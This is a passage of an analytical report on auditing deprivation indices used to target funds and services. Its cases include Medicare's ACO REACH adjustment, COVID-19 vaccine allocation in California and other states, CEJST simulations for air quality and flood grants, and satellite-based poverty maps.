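The CDI does better than the ADI on every row, but the large gains are mostly in measures of poverty. The Social Vulnerability Index draws on much of the same census data as the CDI, and people qualify for Medicaid largely by having low incomes. The improvement is slight for most of the health outcomes. The comparison is good evidence that the CDI identifies poor people better than the ADI did, but it is only weak evidence that the CDI is better at identifying sick people.

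Neither index is a good measure of an individual patient's needs. A correlation of 0.45 means the CDI accounts for about a fifth of the variation in emergency visits between counties. Two patients in the same block group get the same rank, so the CDI cannot account for any difference between them. The rank also describes residents of all ages, whereas most Medicare patients are over 65.

CMS introduced this adjustment because spending in underserved areas has been lower than people's needs would justify. An index that closely followed past spending would give those areas low scores and repeat the problem, so predicting what patients cost would be the wrong test for the adjustment.

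The correction had to lower some places' rankings, and Robst and colleagues expect these to be places with cheap homes and few other signs of hardship. They argue that deprived rural areas should not fall systematically. This follows from the formula, since a place that scores badly on most indicators will rank high once all of them count. It is less reassuring for rural areas where incomes are modest but few people are unemployed or uninsured. If those areas lack doctors, neither index will reflect it, because neither measures access to care. According to the managed-care publication AJMC (2024), a 2024 evaluation in *JAMA Health Forum* found that CMS's changes to the adjustment helped some regions more than others.

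### From the ADI to no area adjustment

CMS changed the formula in ACO REACH twice in two years.

| Year | Area measure | Measure of the patient's own income |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | National ADI rank | Medicaid |
| 2024 | National and state ADI ranks, one third of the score each | Medicaid or the low-income drug subsidy, one third |
| 2025 | CDI rank | Medicaid or the low-income drug subsidy, worth 50 points |

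In the 2024 version, CMS kept the faulty index and tried to compensate for its flaws. It said the new formula would better identify underserved patients in places with a high cost of living. Block groups are ranked within their own state, so poor areas of California are no longer compared with areas of Kansas where homes are cheaper. But home values also vary widely within states, so a block group in Brooklyn would still look prosperous beside an upstate town with cheap houses, however poor its tenants were. The new income measure helped more directly because it is based on the patient rather than the price of nearby homes.

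In 2025 CMS replaced the ADI with the CDI. A patient's score is the CDI rank of their block group, plus 50 points if they had Medicaid or the drug subsidy at any time in the previous 12 months. A patient with Medicaid in a block group ranked 45th therefore scores 95, more than a patient with neither benefit in a block group ranked 90th. The formula can reach poor people who live outside poor areas, which no area index can do alone. It still misses people who qualify for either benefit but have never enrolled.

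Poverty and income count for more in the version of the CDI that CMS documents than in the one Robst and colleagues published. Home value now carries about 5 percent of the total weight, and the share of people below 150 percent of the poverty line carries three times that. CMS's guide also lists an indicator called "has insurance" with a positive weight, which would make well-insured areas look more deprived. This is probably a labelling slip, since the published index uses the share of people without insurance, but an outside researcher would need to confirm that before rebuilding the CDI.

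CMS also renamed the adjustment from the "health equity benchmark adjustment" to the "population adjustment", the term used in the 2025 guide. Medicare made the same change in the Shared Savings Program's rules, according to a summary by HPA (2025). The new name does not affect payments. CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* lists no change to the adjustment, so it probably continued into the model's last year.

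ACO REACH ends on December 31, 2026, according to *Take the LEAD*, a briefing by the law firm Jones Day. Its successor, the Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) model, starts the next day and runs for ten years. After two attempts to improve the area deprivation measure, CMS has left it out of LEAD. CMS's *Performance Year 2027 Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026), which sets out how LEAD will calculate benchmarks, lists no adjustment for area deprivation.

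LEAD offers some help for patients with complex needs. CMS's *LEAD Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes separate benchmarks for seriously ill patients, lower minimum sizes for ACOs that mainly serve them, and a plan to coordinate Medicare with Medicaid in two states. These measures depend on patients' health or insurance. They could reach some people in deprived neighbourhoods, but they do not replace a payment for working there.

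The new adjustments depend mainly on how an ACO's past spending compares with the rest of its region. According to CMS's technical guidance, an ACO whose patients have cost more than others nearby receives an extra 1.5 percent of its benchmark. On the benchmark in the REACH example, that would be about $18 per patient per month, six times the average population adjustment. An ACO whose patients have long gone without care is more likely to count as lower-spending and miss this payment. It can earn an increase for having cost less than its region, but only if it takes on full financial risk. If people across the region have gone without care, the ACO's spending will look normal and it will gain little or nothing from the comparison.

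## Tracing who lived where COVID-19 vaccines were sent

When COVID-19 vaccination began in the United States in December 2020, doses were scarce, and many health officials used area indices to decide which places should get extra. Auditors can trace vaccine doses further than most grants, because health departments keep records of where doses went and how many people in each area received one. These records show large gaps between groups, but it is harder to tell from them whether an index widened or narrowed those gaps.

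### An index built for disasters

The most widely used index was the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. It is meant to find communities that will need support in a natural disaster or an accident such as a chemical spill. Its 15 indicators, grouped into four themes, all come from the American Community Survey.

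| Theme | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | Poverty, unemployment, income per person, adults without a high school diploma |
| Household composition and disability | People aged 65 or over, people aged 17 or under, disability, single-parent households |
| Minority status and language | Racial and ethnic minority residents, limited English |
| Housing type and transportation | Large apartment buildings, mobile homes, crowding, households without a vehicle, group quarters such as dormitories |

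The CDC ranks each tract or county on 15 indicators, adds up the percentile ranks and then ranks the totals. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most vulnerable. Every indicator has equal weight, so poverty counts as much as the share of mobile homes.

The indicators fit a pandemic less well than a hurricane. In a hurricane, people without a car struggle to leave and a mobile home offers little protection. Crowding helps a respiratory virus spread, but a mobile home does not pose the same danger in a pandemic as it does in a storm. A large share of children also raises an area's score, although the first vaccines were only for people aged 16 or over.

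Officials had practical reasons for choosing the SVI anyway. The National Academies had recommended that vaccine access within each priority group favour areas identified by the SVI or a more specific index. At a June 2021 workshop held by AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, one official said the data and instructions were free online. Another said it made sense to pick "what causes the least friction in the moment", and that a CDC index needed little explaining to a governor.

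### Uses of an index

Of the 64 jurisdictions to which the CDC allocated vaccine, 34 states and three cities had included an index in their vaccine plans by the end of March 2021, according to a review by Harald Schmidt and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly half of those states explicitly aimed to make access fairer within each phase of the rollout, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

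Some of the 37 jurisdictions gave disadvantaged areas more doses or appointments, while others used an index to define priority groups, place vaccination sites, direct outreach or monitor who had been vaccinated. Using an index only for outreach does not change how doses are distributed, so simply comparing places with and without an index would mix very different policies.

AcademyHealth reports that one state multiplied each county's eligible population by its SVI percentile and divided its doses in proportion to the results. If two counties each have 10,000 eligible residents and share 6,000 doses, each gets 3,000 without the index. If one is at the 90th percentile and the other at the 30th, their weighted populations are 9,000 and 3,000, so the first gets 4,500 doses and the second 1,500. An 80-year-old in the second county, however poor or frail, then has a third of the chance of getting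 a dose that someone eligible in the first county has. An official from the state said the method made mathematical sense but was very hard to explain to policymakers and the public.

Some people objected to the SVI because it includes race. After Texas threatened to withhold vaccine, Dallas officials dropped a plan to put the city's most vulnerable ZIP codes first. Still, a survey by Schmidt found that 51 percent of Americans supported using indices in this way and 16 percent opposed it.

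Fair distribution also did not guarantee high uptake. An official in another state, which sent extra vaccine to counties with high SVI scores, told the workshop that the state had distributed doses equitably but still lagged in overall vaccination. Most of the people reluctant to be vaccinated there were rural white conservatives, a group planners had not expected to have to target.

### Four definitions of disadvantage

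In *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) identified eight indices in the state and local plans. Only four had public methods and data, so outsiders could not have rebuilt the others as Huynh and colleagues rebuilt CalEnviroScreen. The table shows how those four differ, based mainly on the comparison by Srivastava and colleagues.

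| Index | Smallest area | Indicators | Includes race or ethnicity | Weights | Designed to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Tract | 15 | Yes | Equal | Need for support in disasters |
| Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | Block group | 17 | No | Statistical weights for each indicator | Neighbourhood disadvantage |
| California Healthy Places Index (HPI) | Tract | 25 | No | Fitted to life expectancy | Conditions that predict life expectancy |
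| COVID-19 Community Vulnerability Index (CCVI) | Tract | 40 | Yes | Equal | Resilience to COVID-19 |

Srivastava and colleagues did not measure how many doses each group would gain or lose under each index, but the formulas show who is likely to benefit. The ADI's finer areas should make small pockets of poverty easier to find. But because of its scaling fault, a health department that relied on it would pass over poor tenants in cities with expensive homes. The CCVI covers population density, the health system and places with a high risk of transmission, so a department using it can prioritise a crowded district that the ADI would rank as comfortable.

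How an index measures income also affects who gets priority. The HPI and the SVI use income per person rather than household income. The Public Health Alliance of Southern California's *Healthy Places Index COVID-19 Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explains that household income understates the needs of families with several earners. If eight people share a home and four of them earn $25,000 each, their household income of $100,000 looks prosperous, but they have only $12,500 per person. Crowded homes like this were among the places where the virus could spread most easily.

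Including race probably changes the SVI less than those who object to it suggest. Moving a tract from the 10th to the 95th percentile on the minority indicator alone would raise its average across the 15 indicators by less than 6 points. That could push a tract already near a cutoff over it, but it would not make a prosperous area a priority. The SVI also counts disability, which the ADI and HPI leave out.

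### Shipments in Pennsylvania and Detroit

An audit of Pennsylvania's first 17 weeks of vaccine shipments found that white residents were 25 percent more likely than Black residents to live in a census tract that received doses. If 40 percent of Black residents lived in such a tract, for example, 50 percent of white residents would.

The difference in shipments is a disproportionate effect when measured against equal access, but it doesn't show that an index failed, because it can't establish whether Pennsylvania used one to choose the destinations. Early doses in the United States were mainly for health workers and care-home residents, so the pattern may reflect where hospitals and pharmacies already were. If so, the state could be criticised for relying on existing healthcare sites without correcting for their uneven spread.

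Counting the tracts that received shipments is also a rough measure of access. Tracts are small, so many people can easily reach a pharmacy in a neighbouring tract. A tract that received 100 doses counts the same as one that received 10,000.

*Spatial modeling of vaccine deserts as barriers to controlling SARS-CoV-2* finds that tracts in the Detroit area with a higher share of Black residents had 38 percent fewer vaccination sites serving them than nearby tracts with fewer Black residents. Yet majority-Black tracts had 406 more doses available each day per 100,000 people, because their sites were larger. An audit's conclusion about whether Black residents were worse off would therefore depend on whether it counted sites or doses. Both measures could be informative, since a large central site may have plenty of doses and still be hard to reach without a car.

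### California's 40 percent reservation

California used a published rule to reserve vaccine doses for disadvantaged areas. *The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities* (Kwan, Vargo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule worked. The team includes staff of the state health department, which ran the policy.

The state chose the HPI partly because Proposition 209, which put the ban on racial preferences into California's constitution, kept it from using race. Kwan and colleagues say this ruled out the SVI, but Srivastava and colleagues note that users may omit variables from it, so the state could perhaps have dropped the minority indicator and kept the rest. The HPI also had supporters in local health departments, which had helped develop it, and its weights were based on a health outcome.

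But that outcome was life expectancy, not the risk of catching or dying from COVID-19. Economic conditions make up 32 percent of the HPI, education 19 percent, transportation 16 percent and housing 5 percent. Crowding is one of five housing indicators, so it would account for about 1 percent of the score if the five counted equally.

From March 2, 2021, the state sent 40 percent of its vaccine supply to the quarter of ZIP codes with the lowest HPI scores and 20 percent to each of the other three quarters. The lowest quarter had 27.0 percent of the population and the highest had 23.7 percent, so the state sent about 75 percent more vaccine per person to the lowest quarter than to the highest.

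Whether 40 percent was generous depends on the baseline, as it does with climate funds. It was well above the lowest-scoring quarter of tracts' share of the population, but close to their share of California's recorded COVID-19 cases and deaths, which was 37 percent up to June 2021. The baseline also matters for race. In a simulation of federal vaccine guidelines, *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) finds that Black and Indigenous people's share of vaccines would be larger than their share of the population but considerably smaller than their share of deaths.

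The Healthy Places Index (HPI) scores census tracts, but California allocated doses by ZIP code because that made deliveries simpler to track. ZIP codes, which were designed for delivering mail, are often much larger than tracts, so a poor neighbourhood can lose its priority because it shares a ZIP code with richer ones.

The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties organisation, analysed what this would do and found 469 tracts in the lowest-scoring quarter of the state but outside the priority ZIP codes. These tracts had more than 2 million residents and included Chinatown in San Francisco and Susanville in the rural north-east.

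Kwan and colleagues count 1,949 tracts in the lowest quarter, with 9.4 million residents, so the ZIP code rule left out nearly a quarter of these tracts and more than a fifth of their residents. The rule must also have included many people from better-off tracts. If 2 million of the 9.4 million lived outside the priority ZIP codes, about 7.4 million lived inside them. Those ZIP codes had 10.6 million residents, so roughly 3 in 10 lived in tracts that would not have qualified on their own. These figures are rough because the two sources use population data from different years.

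The ACLU also found that Latino people made up 53 percent of residents in the omitted tracts, compared with about 38 percent of the state. For Black people the figures were 8 and 6 percent. Both groups were therefore overrepresented among the people left out, but this doesn't show that the switch to ZIP codes excluded them at a higher rate than other people in low-scoring tracts, because those tracts have large Latino populations in general. To test that, an auditor would compare the omitted low-scoring tracts with the low-scoring tracts that kept their priority. If the tracts that kept priority were 60 percent Latino, for example, the switch would have left out a smaller share of Latino residents than of other residents.

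The priority areas were also unevenly spread across the state. They covered 400 ZIP codes with about 8 million eligible people, and only ten of those ZIP codes were in the Bay Area, according to ABC7 News' *10 Bay Area ZIP codes prioritized for COVID-19 vaccine*.

### Doses received in the priority areas

The table uses Kwan and colleagues' counts of doses administered between December 2020 and June 2021, by quarter of the ZIP code ranking.

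| HPI quarter | Share of population | Share of supply from March 2 | Doses administered | Doses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 27.0% | 40% | 9.0 million | 85 |
| Second lowest | 25.2% | 20% | 10.0 million | 101 |
| Second highest | 23.9% | 20% | 10.5 million | 112 |
| Highest scores | 23.7% | 20% | 12.4 million | 134 |

The lowest quarter received about 22 percent of all doses, less than its share of the population and little more than half the share reserved for it. This is partly because the count includes 11 weeks before the reservation began, when the vaccine went to older people, health workers and others in priority groups.

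Timing can't explain all of the shortfall. Residents of the priority areas had received 2 million doses by early March and received about 7 million after that. Those 7 million would be 40 percent of all later doses only if California had already given about 24 million doses, more than half of the total, by early March. But weekly vaccinations did not peak until late March and April, so residents of the priority areas almost certainly received less than 40 percent of the doses given after the reservation began.

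The gap in weekly vaccination rates started to shrink in March, and in June the lowest-scoring quarter of areas had the highest monthly rate for the first time. By then, high-scoring areas had fewer unvaccinated people left, so some of this catching up would probably have happened without the reserved doses.

The best evidence that the policy helped comes from an evaluation by Christopher Hoover and colleagues. Kwan and colleagues, who include Hoover, report its results. The evaluation used quasi-experimental and counterfactual methods to estimate what would have happened in the priority areas without the policy, and found that the reservation prevented 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospitalisations and 679 deaths there over eight months.

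An estimate like this assumes that areas that got priority and areas that did not were otherwise comparable. The evaluators tested that assumption, tried different models and allowed for immunity from earlier infections, and the results held up. Vaccination rates stayed lower in the priority areas, but a policy can prevent hundreds of deaths in an area that still does worse than others. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence than a comparison of vaccination rates, which would suggest that the policy had failed.

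The 679 deaths are not the net number of lives saved in California, because while vaccine was scarce, every extra dose for the priority areas was one fewer for somewhere else, and some people there may have fallen ill as a result. The targeting probably still saved lives overall, since the lowest-scoring tracts had a COVID-19 death rate of 210 per 100,000, three times that of the highest-scoring ones. An estimate of the statewide effect would also need to count infections that vaccination in the priority areas prevented elsewhere.

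### Doses taken by people from elsewhere

A poor neighbourhood can end up with few vaccinated residents for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If the index or its boundaries leave the neighbourhood out, as happened with California's ZIP codes, officials need to change them. If officials send doses to areas with large hospitals and pharmacies, they need to use an index or some other measure of need instead. If the doses arrive but people from other areas take the appointments, a better index or better boundaries won't help, and clinics have to reserve appointments for residents.

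Online booking makes it more likely that people from outside a priority area will take its vaccine appointments, because anyone with a flexible schedule and a car can book at a clinic there. AcademyHealth reports that one state tried to prevent this by "geofencing" its booking system to give people in disadvantaged ZIP codes priority for appointments.

An auditor could measure the problem directly:

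Outsider share = doses given in priority areas to people who live elsewhere ÷ all doses given in priority areas

Tracing who received the vaccines sent to an area requires both the clinic's location and the patient's home address for each dose. Shipment records include only the clinic's location, and counts of vaccinated residents are based only on home addresses. For example, a clinic in a priority area might receive 1,000 doses and give 400 of them to people from outside the area, while 300 residents get vaccinated elsewhere. The shipment record would show 1,000 doses for the area and the coverage record would show 900. These totals are close even though 40 percent of the clinic's doses went to outsiders.

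California's published totals have the same limitation. The state reserved 40 percent of supply for the priority areas, but they received a smaller share of doses. Outsiders may have taken many of the reserved doses, but it is equally possible that clinics had unused doses because fewer residents came forward. Kwan and colleagues link COVID-19 cases to patients' home addresses but describe vaccinations only as doses administered by ZIP code. If that means the clinic's ZIP code, the priority areas' totals would include outsiders' doses, and residents would have received even fewer than the table suggests.

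### Why the gaps are hard to explain

The Public Policy Institute of California's *Improving COVID Vaccine Equity in California* (2021) reports that ZIP codes with more targeted supply had higher vaccination rates. It also reports that high-poverty ZIP codes were still about 17 percentage points behind low-poverty ones in October 2021, six months after everyone aged 16 or over became eligible. The gap between areas with large and small Latino populations narrowed considerably over the same months.

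Age accounts for some of these differences. Older people became eligible first and had more reason to get vaccinated, and poor and Latino areas have fewer older residents. When PPIC adjusted for residents' median age, the relationship between poverty and low vaccination weakened. An auditor who ignored age would blame dose allocation for a gap that came partly from the eligibility rules, which themselves favoured areas with more older people.

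The choice of control variables can reverse a finding. *Neighborhood-level COVID vaccination and booster disparities*, a study of California ZIP codes, finds that areas with a higher share of Black residents had lower vaccination rates in a model with few adjustments, but higher rates once the model included other characteristics. The first result describes the gap that Black neighbourhoods experienced, while the second compares them with otherwise similar places. As in Liévanos's study of pollution, adjusting for disadvantages that result from segregation can hide part of the harm.

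Disability, which the HPI does not measure, was the strongest predictor of low vaccination in that study. California's reservation of doses could therefore have missed areas where many people have trouble getting to a clinic. The pattern is across ZIP codes, so it doesn't show that disabled people themselves were less likely to be vaccinated.

Several policies also changed at once. From October 2020, California's larger counties could not relax their pandemic restrictions until infection levels in their lowest-scoring tracts met a set standard. In March 2021 the state promised looser thresholds for reopening once the priority ZIP codes had received 2 million doses, and again at 4 million. Counties therefore had a reason to vaccinate people in those areas quickly, whatever their share of the supply. A chart of vaccination rates before and after March can't separate the effect of this incentive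 from that of the extra doses.

The fall in infections is also hard to attribute to the 40 percent reservation. Cedars-Sinai's *COVID-19 Vaccination Reduced Disease Disparities Between Low- and High-Income Communities* reports that, across 81 Los Angeles communities, poorer places had more COVID-19 than richer ones in the surges of July 2020 and January 2021, but the difference had disappeared by September 2021. The researchers attribute this partly to public health programmes such as the reservation. But poorer communities had already had far more infections, which left more of their residents with some immunity.

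Individual records show a gap in vaccination that area-level data can hide. By April 2022, about 57 percent of people in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, had received at least one dose, compared with 84 percent of all Californians aged five and over, according to the California Health Care Foundation. This 27-point gap was slightly wider than the previous summer's, although the state had since launched a $350 million programme to raise vaccination rates among low-income residents. Medi-Cal members live in rich ZIP codes as well as poor ones, and the reservation of doses gave no priority to members living outside the lowest-scoring quarter of ZIP codes.

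## Simulating other ways to target the same funds

Records of grants and doses show what happened under the rule a government used, but not who would have gained if it had spent the same money differently. Researchers can estimate this with a simulation. They hold the budget fixed, apply each targeting rule in turn, and use a model to predict the results for each group:

Effect on group g of switching from rule A to rule B = predicted outcome for g under B − predicted outcome for g under A

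Recalculating CalEnviroScreen (CES) showed which tracts would gain or lose a designation, but not whether anyone would be healthier or safer as a result. A simulation can address that question, but it needs more assumptions because the researcher has to model how spending leads to cleaner air, drier houses or fewer infections.

### Cleaner air in CEJST tracts

In *Air quality policy should quantify effects on disparities*, Wang, Apte and colleagues (2023) modelled how fine-particle pollution would change if the federal government used CEJST, the threshold tool behind Justice40, to decide where to cut emissions. They compared three 20-year scenarios. In one, emissions keep changing at their historical rates everywhere. In the other two, emissions fall two or four times as fast in CEJST tracts and at the historical rate elsewhere. They used the InMAP air-quality model to estimate how the pollution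 spreads and how much of it people breathe.

At the start, exposure was 20 percent above the population average for Black residents, 14 percent above for Asian residents and 10 percent above for Hispanic residents. It was 7 percent below average for white residents. The gap for low-income people was only about 3 percent.

Every group breathes cleaner air in all three scenarios, and the faster cuts eliminate the gaps for low-income people and for residents of CEJST tracts. The racial gaps shrink when measured in micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, but not as a percentage of the average. For the most exposed racial group, the percentage gap ends up wider than it is today or would be without the extra cuts.

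Suppose average exposure falls from 8 to 5 micrograms and one group's exposure falls from 9.6 to 6.1. The absolute gap narrows from 1.6 to 1.1, but the relative gap widens from 20 to 22 percent. The relative gap narrows only if the group's exposure falls by a larger percentage than average exposure does.

The absolute gap is the better guide to health, because harm depends on how much pollution people breathe. But it shrinks whenever the air gets cleaner for everyone, even if the policy doesn't change who breathes the dirtiest air. *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state* finds that the absolute gap in pollution from California's motor vehicles fell from 0.47 to 0.18 micrograms between 2002 and 2019, while the relative gap stayed at about 15 percent. *Eliminating air pollution disparities requires more than emission reduction* points out that if the relative gap never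 changes, only ending all emissions can close the absolute gap.

Wang and colleagues add extra cuts to existing ones rather than dividing a fixed budget, so no place gives anything up. They also assume that Justice40 could double or quadruple the pace of cuts and that the population does not change for 20 years. If the programme were less targeted than in their scenarios, they expect results between the historical trend and the faster scenarios.

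*Air quality related equity implications of U.S. decarbonization policy* comes closer to a fixed budget, because it sets a national target for cutting carbon dioxide and varies which sources make the cuts. With a 50 percent cut, the average exposure gap for racial and ethnic minorities rises slightly, from 12.4 to 13.1 percent, and no other mix of cuts would narrow it substantially. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about choosing cuts by location, citing their own earlier finding that this could in theory eliminate racial gaps without sacrificing overall air quality. Both findings could be right, since a carbon target counts a tonne cut beside a crowded neighbourhood the same as one cut in open country.

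### Race as an indicator

Wang and colleagues think their result probably arose because CEJST does not take race into account. When they varied their assumptions, both the absolute and the relative racial gaps fell only if the extra cuts took place in or upwind of communities of colour. The Biden administration had deliberately left race out, partly so that the programme could survive a legal challenge, according to The New York Times' *Signature Biden Program Won’t Fix Racial Gap in Air Quality, Study Suggests* (2023).

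Other features of CEJST could also explain the result. The tracts it selects hold about 34 percent of the US population, so the goal of giving them 40 percent of the benefits favours them only slightly. A tract can qualify because of a burden unrelated to air pollution, such as flood risk, and cutting emissions there may do little for the neighbourhoods with the dirtiest air.

Wang and colleagues also did not add race to CEJST and rerun the simulation. Because the tool requires a tract to be low-income as well as burdened, counting race as another burden would have added only low-income tracts. A middle-income Black neighbourhood beside a freeway would still have failed the income test, even though exposure differs much more by race than by income.

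That difference is the main empirical argument for including race, because it makes income a poor substitute. Another argument is based on responsibility. Wang and colleagues argue that because past discrimination helped to create the pattern, governments will find it harder to undo if they cannot consider who lives where. WE ACT's *Collaborative Research Paper Highlights Need for Targeted Solutions* uses the study to call for emission cuts targeted at communities of colour.

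The most immediate argument against including race is legal. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in college admissions, and a tool that included race could not direct money to anyone if a court struck it down. Race is also an imprecise guide to pollution, so an index that gave it much weight could rank a community of colour with fairly clean air above a white community with dirty air.

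An agency can avoid part of this dispute by using race to check a rule rather than to choose tracts. Wang and colleagues recommend that agencies predict how each proposed policy would affect racial gaps before adopting it. They also suggest changing which locations CEJST covers or setting priorities among them. Researchers can now model air pollution in cities at a resolution of a kilometre, so for that harm, using race as a check seems better than using it as a stand-in for exposure. The case for a race indicator is stronger where the harm is hard to measure directly, as with decades of underinvestment or illnesses that hospital records miss.

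### Raising houses in Gloucester City

*Funding rules that promote equity in climate adaptation outcomes* (Pollack, Santamaria-Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) tested CEJST under a fixed budget. It simulated Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grants for raising houses above flood level in Gloucester City, a small, economically distressed city in New Jersey.

They measured each household's risk burden, which is the expected annual flood damage divided by the value of the house. One house worth $443,000 had a burden of 19 percent, or about $84,000 a year, and another worth $109,000 had a burden of 43 percent, or about $47,000 a year. A rule based on dollar losses therefore favours the expensive house, although the owner of the cheaper one stands to lose a much larger share of its value.

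Pollack and colleagues compared six rules on three outcomes: total net benefit, the highest burden left on any household, and inequality in the remaining burden between cheap and expensive houses. The table shows the effect on inequality for budgets of $1 million to $3 million, the range in the city's flood plan.

| Which houses get money first | Where most of the benefits must go | Inequality in burden |
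|---|---|---|
| Largest net benefit | Anywhere | Rises |
| Largest reduction in burden | Anywhere | Falls |
| Highest initial burden | Anywhere | Falls |
| Largest net benefit | Low- and moderate-income block groups | Rises |
| Largest net benefit | Tracts with high Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) scores | Rises |
| Largest net benefit | CEJST tracts (FEMA's rule under Justice40) | Rises slightly |

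The two rules based on burden also produced about as much total net benefit as the rules designed to maximise it. FEMA's CEJST rule did worst overall and limited both equity and economic benefit at every budget.

CEJST designated only one tract in the city, based on its low incomes and its transport and pollution burdens. That tract was at the 20th percentile nationally for flood risk and had few houses in danger. Another tract was at the 70th percentile for flood risk but was not designated because it was at the 59th percentile for low income, below the cutoff of the 65th.

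Requiring most of the benefits to go to the designated tract also limits what the city can do elsewhere. If raising houses in that tract could produce at most $100,000 in benefits, the benefits outside it would have to total less than $100,000, however large the city's grant. In Gloucester City, raising the flood-prone houses in the designated tract would cost more than it saved, so the city could not use the money for the households with the highest burdens.

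The comparison exaggerates how much of the problem comes from using tracts, because the burden rules drop FEMA's area requirement and also stop ranking houses by dollars. Pollack and colleagues did not test a rule that ranks houses by burden within designated tracts. The rule that ranks by dollars with no area requirement also did not fund the most burdened house at $1 million, and it increased inequality more than the CEJST rule did. The burden rules also have an advantage because two of the three outcomes measure burden.

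The results also depend on the assumptions that owners accept the offer and that climate change does not worsen flood hazards. The study counts burden the same for rich and poor households and does not compare racial groups. It is good evidence that a tract designation can miss households at high risk, but not that it misses them more often in any particular group. It also does not show that all area rules fail as badly as CEJST. New Jersey's own definition of overburdened communities, which covers most of the city's block groups, did better on every outcome.

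Rudik and colleagues found something similar when they simulated moving federal climate adaptation money between tracts nationwide. Simply shifting money to designated tracts worsened its targeting of climate risk. But moving it from the least exposed undesignated tracts to the most exposed designated ones would meet the 40 percent goal and also improve the targeting. A designation may therefore work better when agencies combine it with a measure of the specific risk they want to reduce.

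### CEJST after January 2025

The White House council released version 2 of CEJST in December 2024. The next month, President Trump revoked the Justice40 order, which ended both the programme and the tool, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Rescinded Biden’s Executive Order 14008 Establishing Justice40 Initiative* (2025). The Energy Department also withdrew its Justice40 guidance that month, according to the Harvard program's *DOE Rescinded Guidance for DEI and EJ Programs* (2025).

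The White House took the map offline on January 22, 2025, according to *Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool*, the page that now hosts an unofficial copy. Inside Climate News' *‘Canary in a Coal Mine’* dates the removal a day earlier and reports that both federal and state agencies had used the tool. A coalition of data groups restored a working copy in less than three days, according to Wilkins-Steinrueck, Nost and Gehrke's *Trump Removes Access to CEJST, Our New Coalition Restores It*. Researchers can still use the copy to audit the tool, but the tool no longer directs federal money.

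The EPA's environmental justice grants, a separate programme, are still in dispute. *Trump’s EPA Unlawfully Cancelled Environmental Justice Grants, Judge Rules* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge voided the EPA's guidance for cancelling $2.8 billion of the grants but did not order the agency to resume running the programme. Representatives of the affected communities had filed a new case by September, according to *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding* (Green, 2026).

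### A vaccine rule with a penalty for unfairness

Instead of comparing existing rules, Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025), in *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, built fairness into a new one. They simulated about 146,000 residents of Johnson County, Iowa, with their contacts at home, school and work, and divided a limited supply of COVID-19 vaccine among 72 block groups. The rule looks for the allocation with the highest score:

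Score = share of infections averted − α × disparity

Disparity is the infection rate in a protected group divided by the rate among everyone else, and it counts as 1 if the protected group has the lower rate. An allocation's score is the share of infections it averts minus α times its disparity, so a higher α gives disparity more weight. Suppose one allocation averts 40 percent of infections with a disparity of 1.4, and another averts 38 percent with a disparity of 1. If α is 0, the first scores higher. If α is 0.5, the scores are −0.30 and −0.12, so the second scores higher.

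This is a penalty rather than a strict limit, so an unequal allocation can still be chosen if it averts enough infections. The number of doses is the only fixed constraint. A second version instead requires a minimum share of infections averted and minimises a combination of disparity and doses.

In the main test, the protected group was residents of tracts with SVI scores above 0.8. With enough vaccine for 5 percent of the county, the rule that ignored disparity left this group with an infection rate 40 percent higher than everyone else's. The rules that penalised disparity closed this gap with the same supply, while the rule that ignored it needed about three times as many doses. Across all the amounts of vaccine tested, the rules that penalised disparity raised the overall infection rate by at most 3 percent.

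Making the allocation fairer sacrifices so little here partly because Keithley and colleagues' disease model makes residents of high-SVI tracts more susceptible to infection, so vaccinating them first also slows the disease efficiently. They also chose allocations using a model without this adjustment, then tested them in the model that had it. The protected group's infection rate rose to as much as three times that of other residents, even when the rule penalised disparity. A health department that misjudged how strongly the SVI predicts infection could therefore misdirect doses while believing that its rule was fair.

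The model also assumes that people use every dose and that vaccination gives perfect immunity. Neither was true of real vaccination campaigns. The 3 percent figure is approximate because the method adds one shipment at a time and may miss the best allocation. When essential workers were the protected group, the rule with the heaviest penalty produced fewer infections than the rule that aimed only to reduce infections. That could not happen if the method had found the best allocation for the infections-only rule.

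In another simulation, clinics in each block group made essential workers and people over 65 five times as likely as others to get a dose. The size of the penalty then made almost no difference to infections or to the disparity for essential workers. Targeting by area matters less when clinics can also prioritise people at higher risk.

### Poverty maps from satellite images

Many countries lack recent poverty data for small areas, so researchers train machine-learning models to predict poverty from satellite images. Governments have used the resulting maps to target aid in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Auditors can check the maps against surveys and count the poor areas they miss.

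In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) carried out an early audit across ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Peru and the United States. For each country, they trained a model on three quarters of the regions and tested it on the rest. They then simulated a programme that gives aid to the fifth of regions with the lowest predicted wealth, and compared those regions with the poorest fifth according to survey data. Both groups are the same size, so each region wrongly included takes the place of a poorer one.

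Across the ten countries, the maps identified 54 to 71 percent of the poorest regions. They were usually less accurate when the programme covered only cities (46 to 65 percent) or only rural areas (38 to 73 percent). Much of their accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural areas, which helps little in deciding which of two villages is poorer.

Who loses out depends on which of two errors is larger. The models tend to predict values too close to the average, which makes poor rural areas look better off than they are. In eight countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than survey data would have given them. But the models also treat dense building as a sign of wealth, which hides poor city neighbourhoods. The second error seems larger in the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to urban living. Rural areas there got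 2 to 3 percentage points too much.

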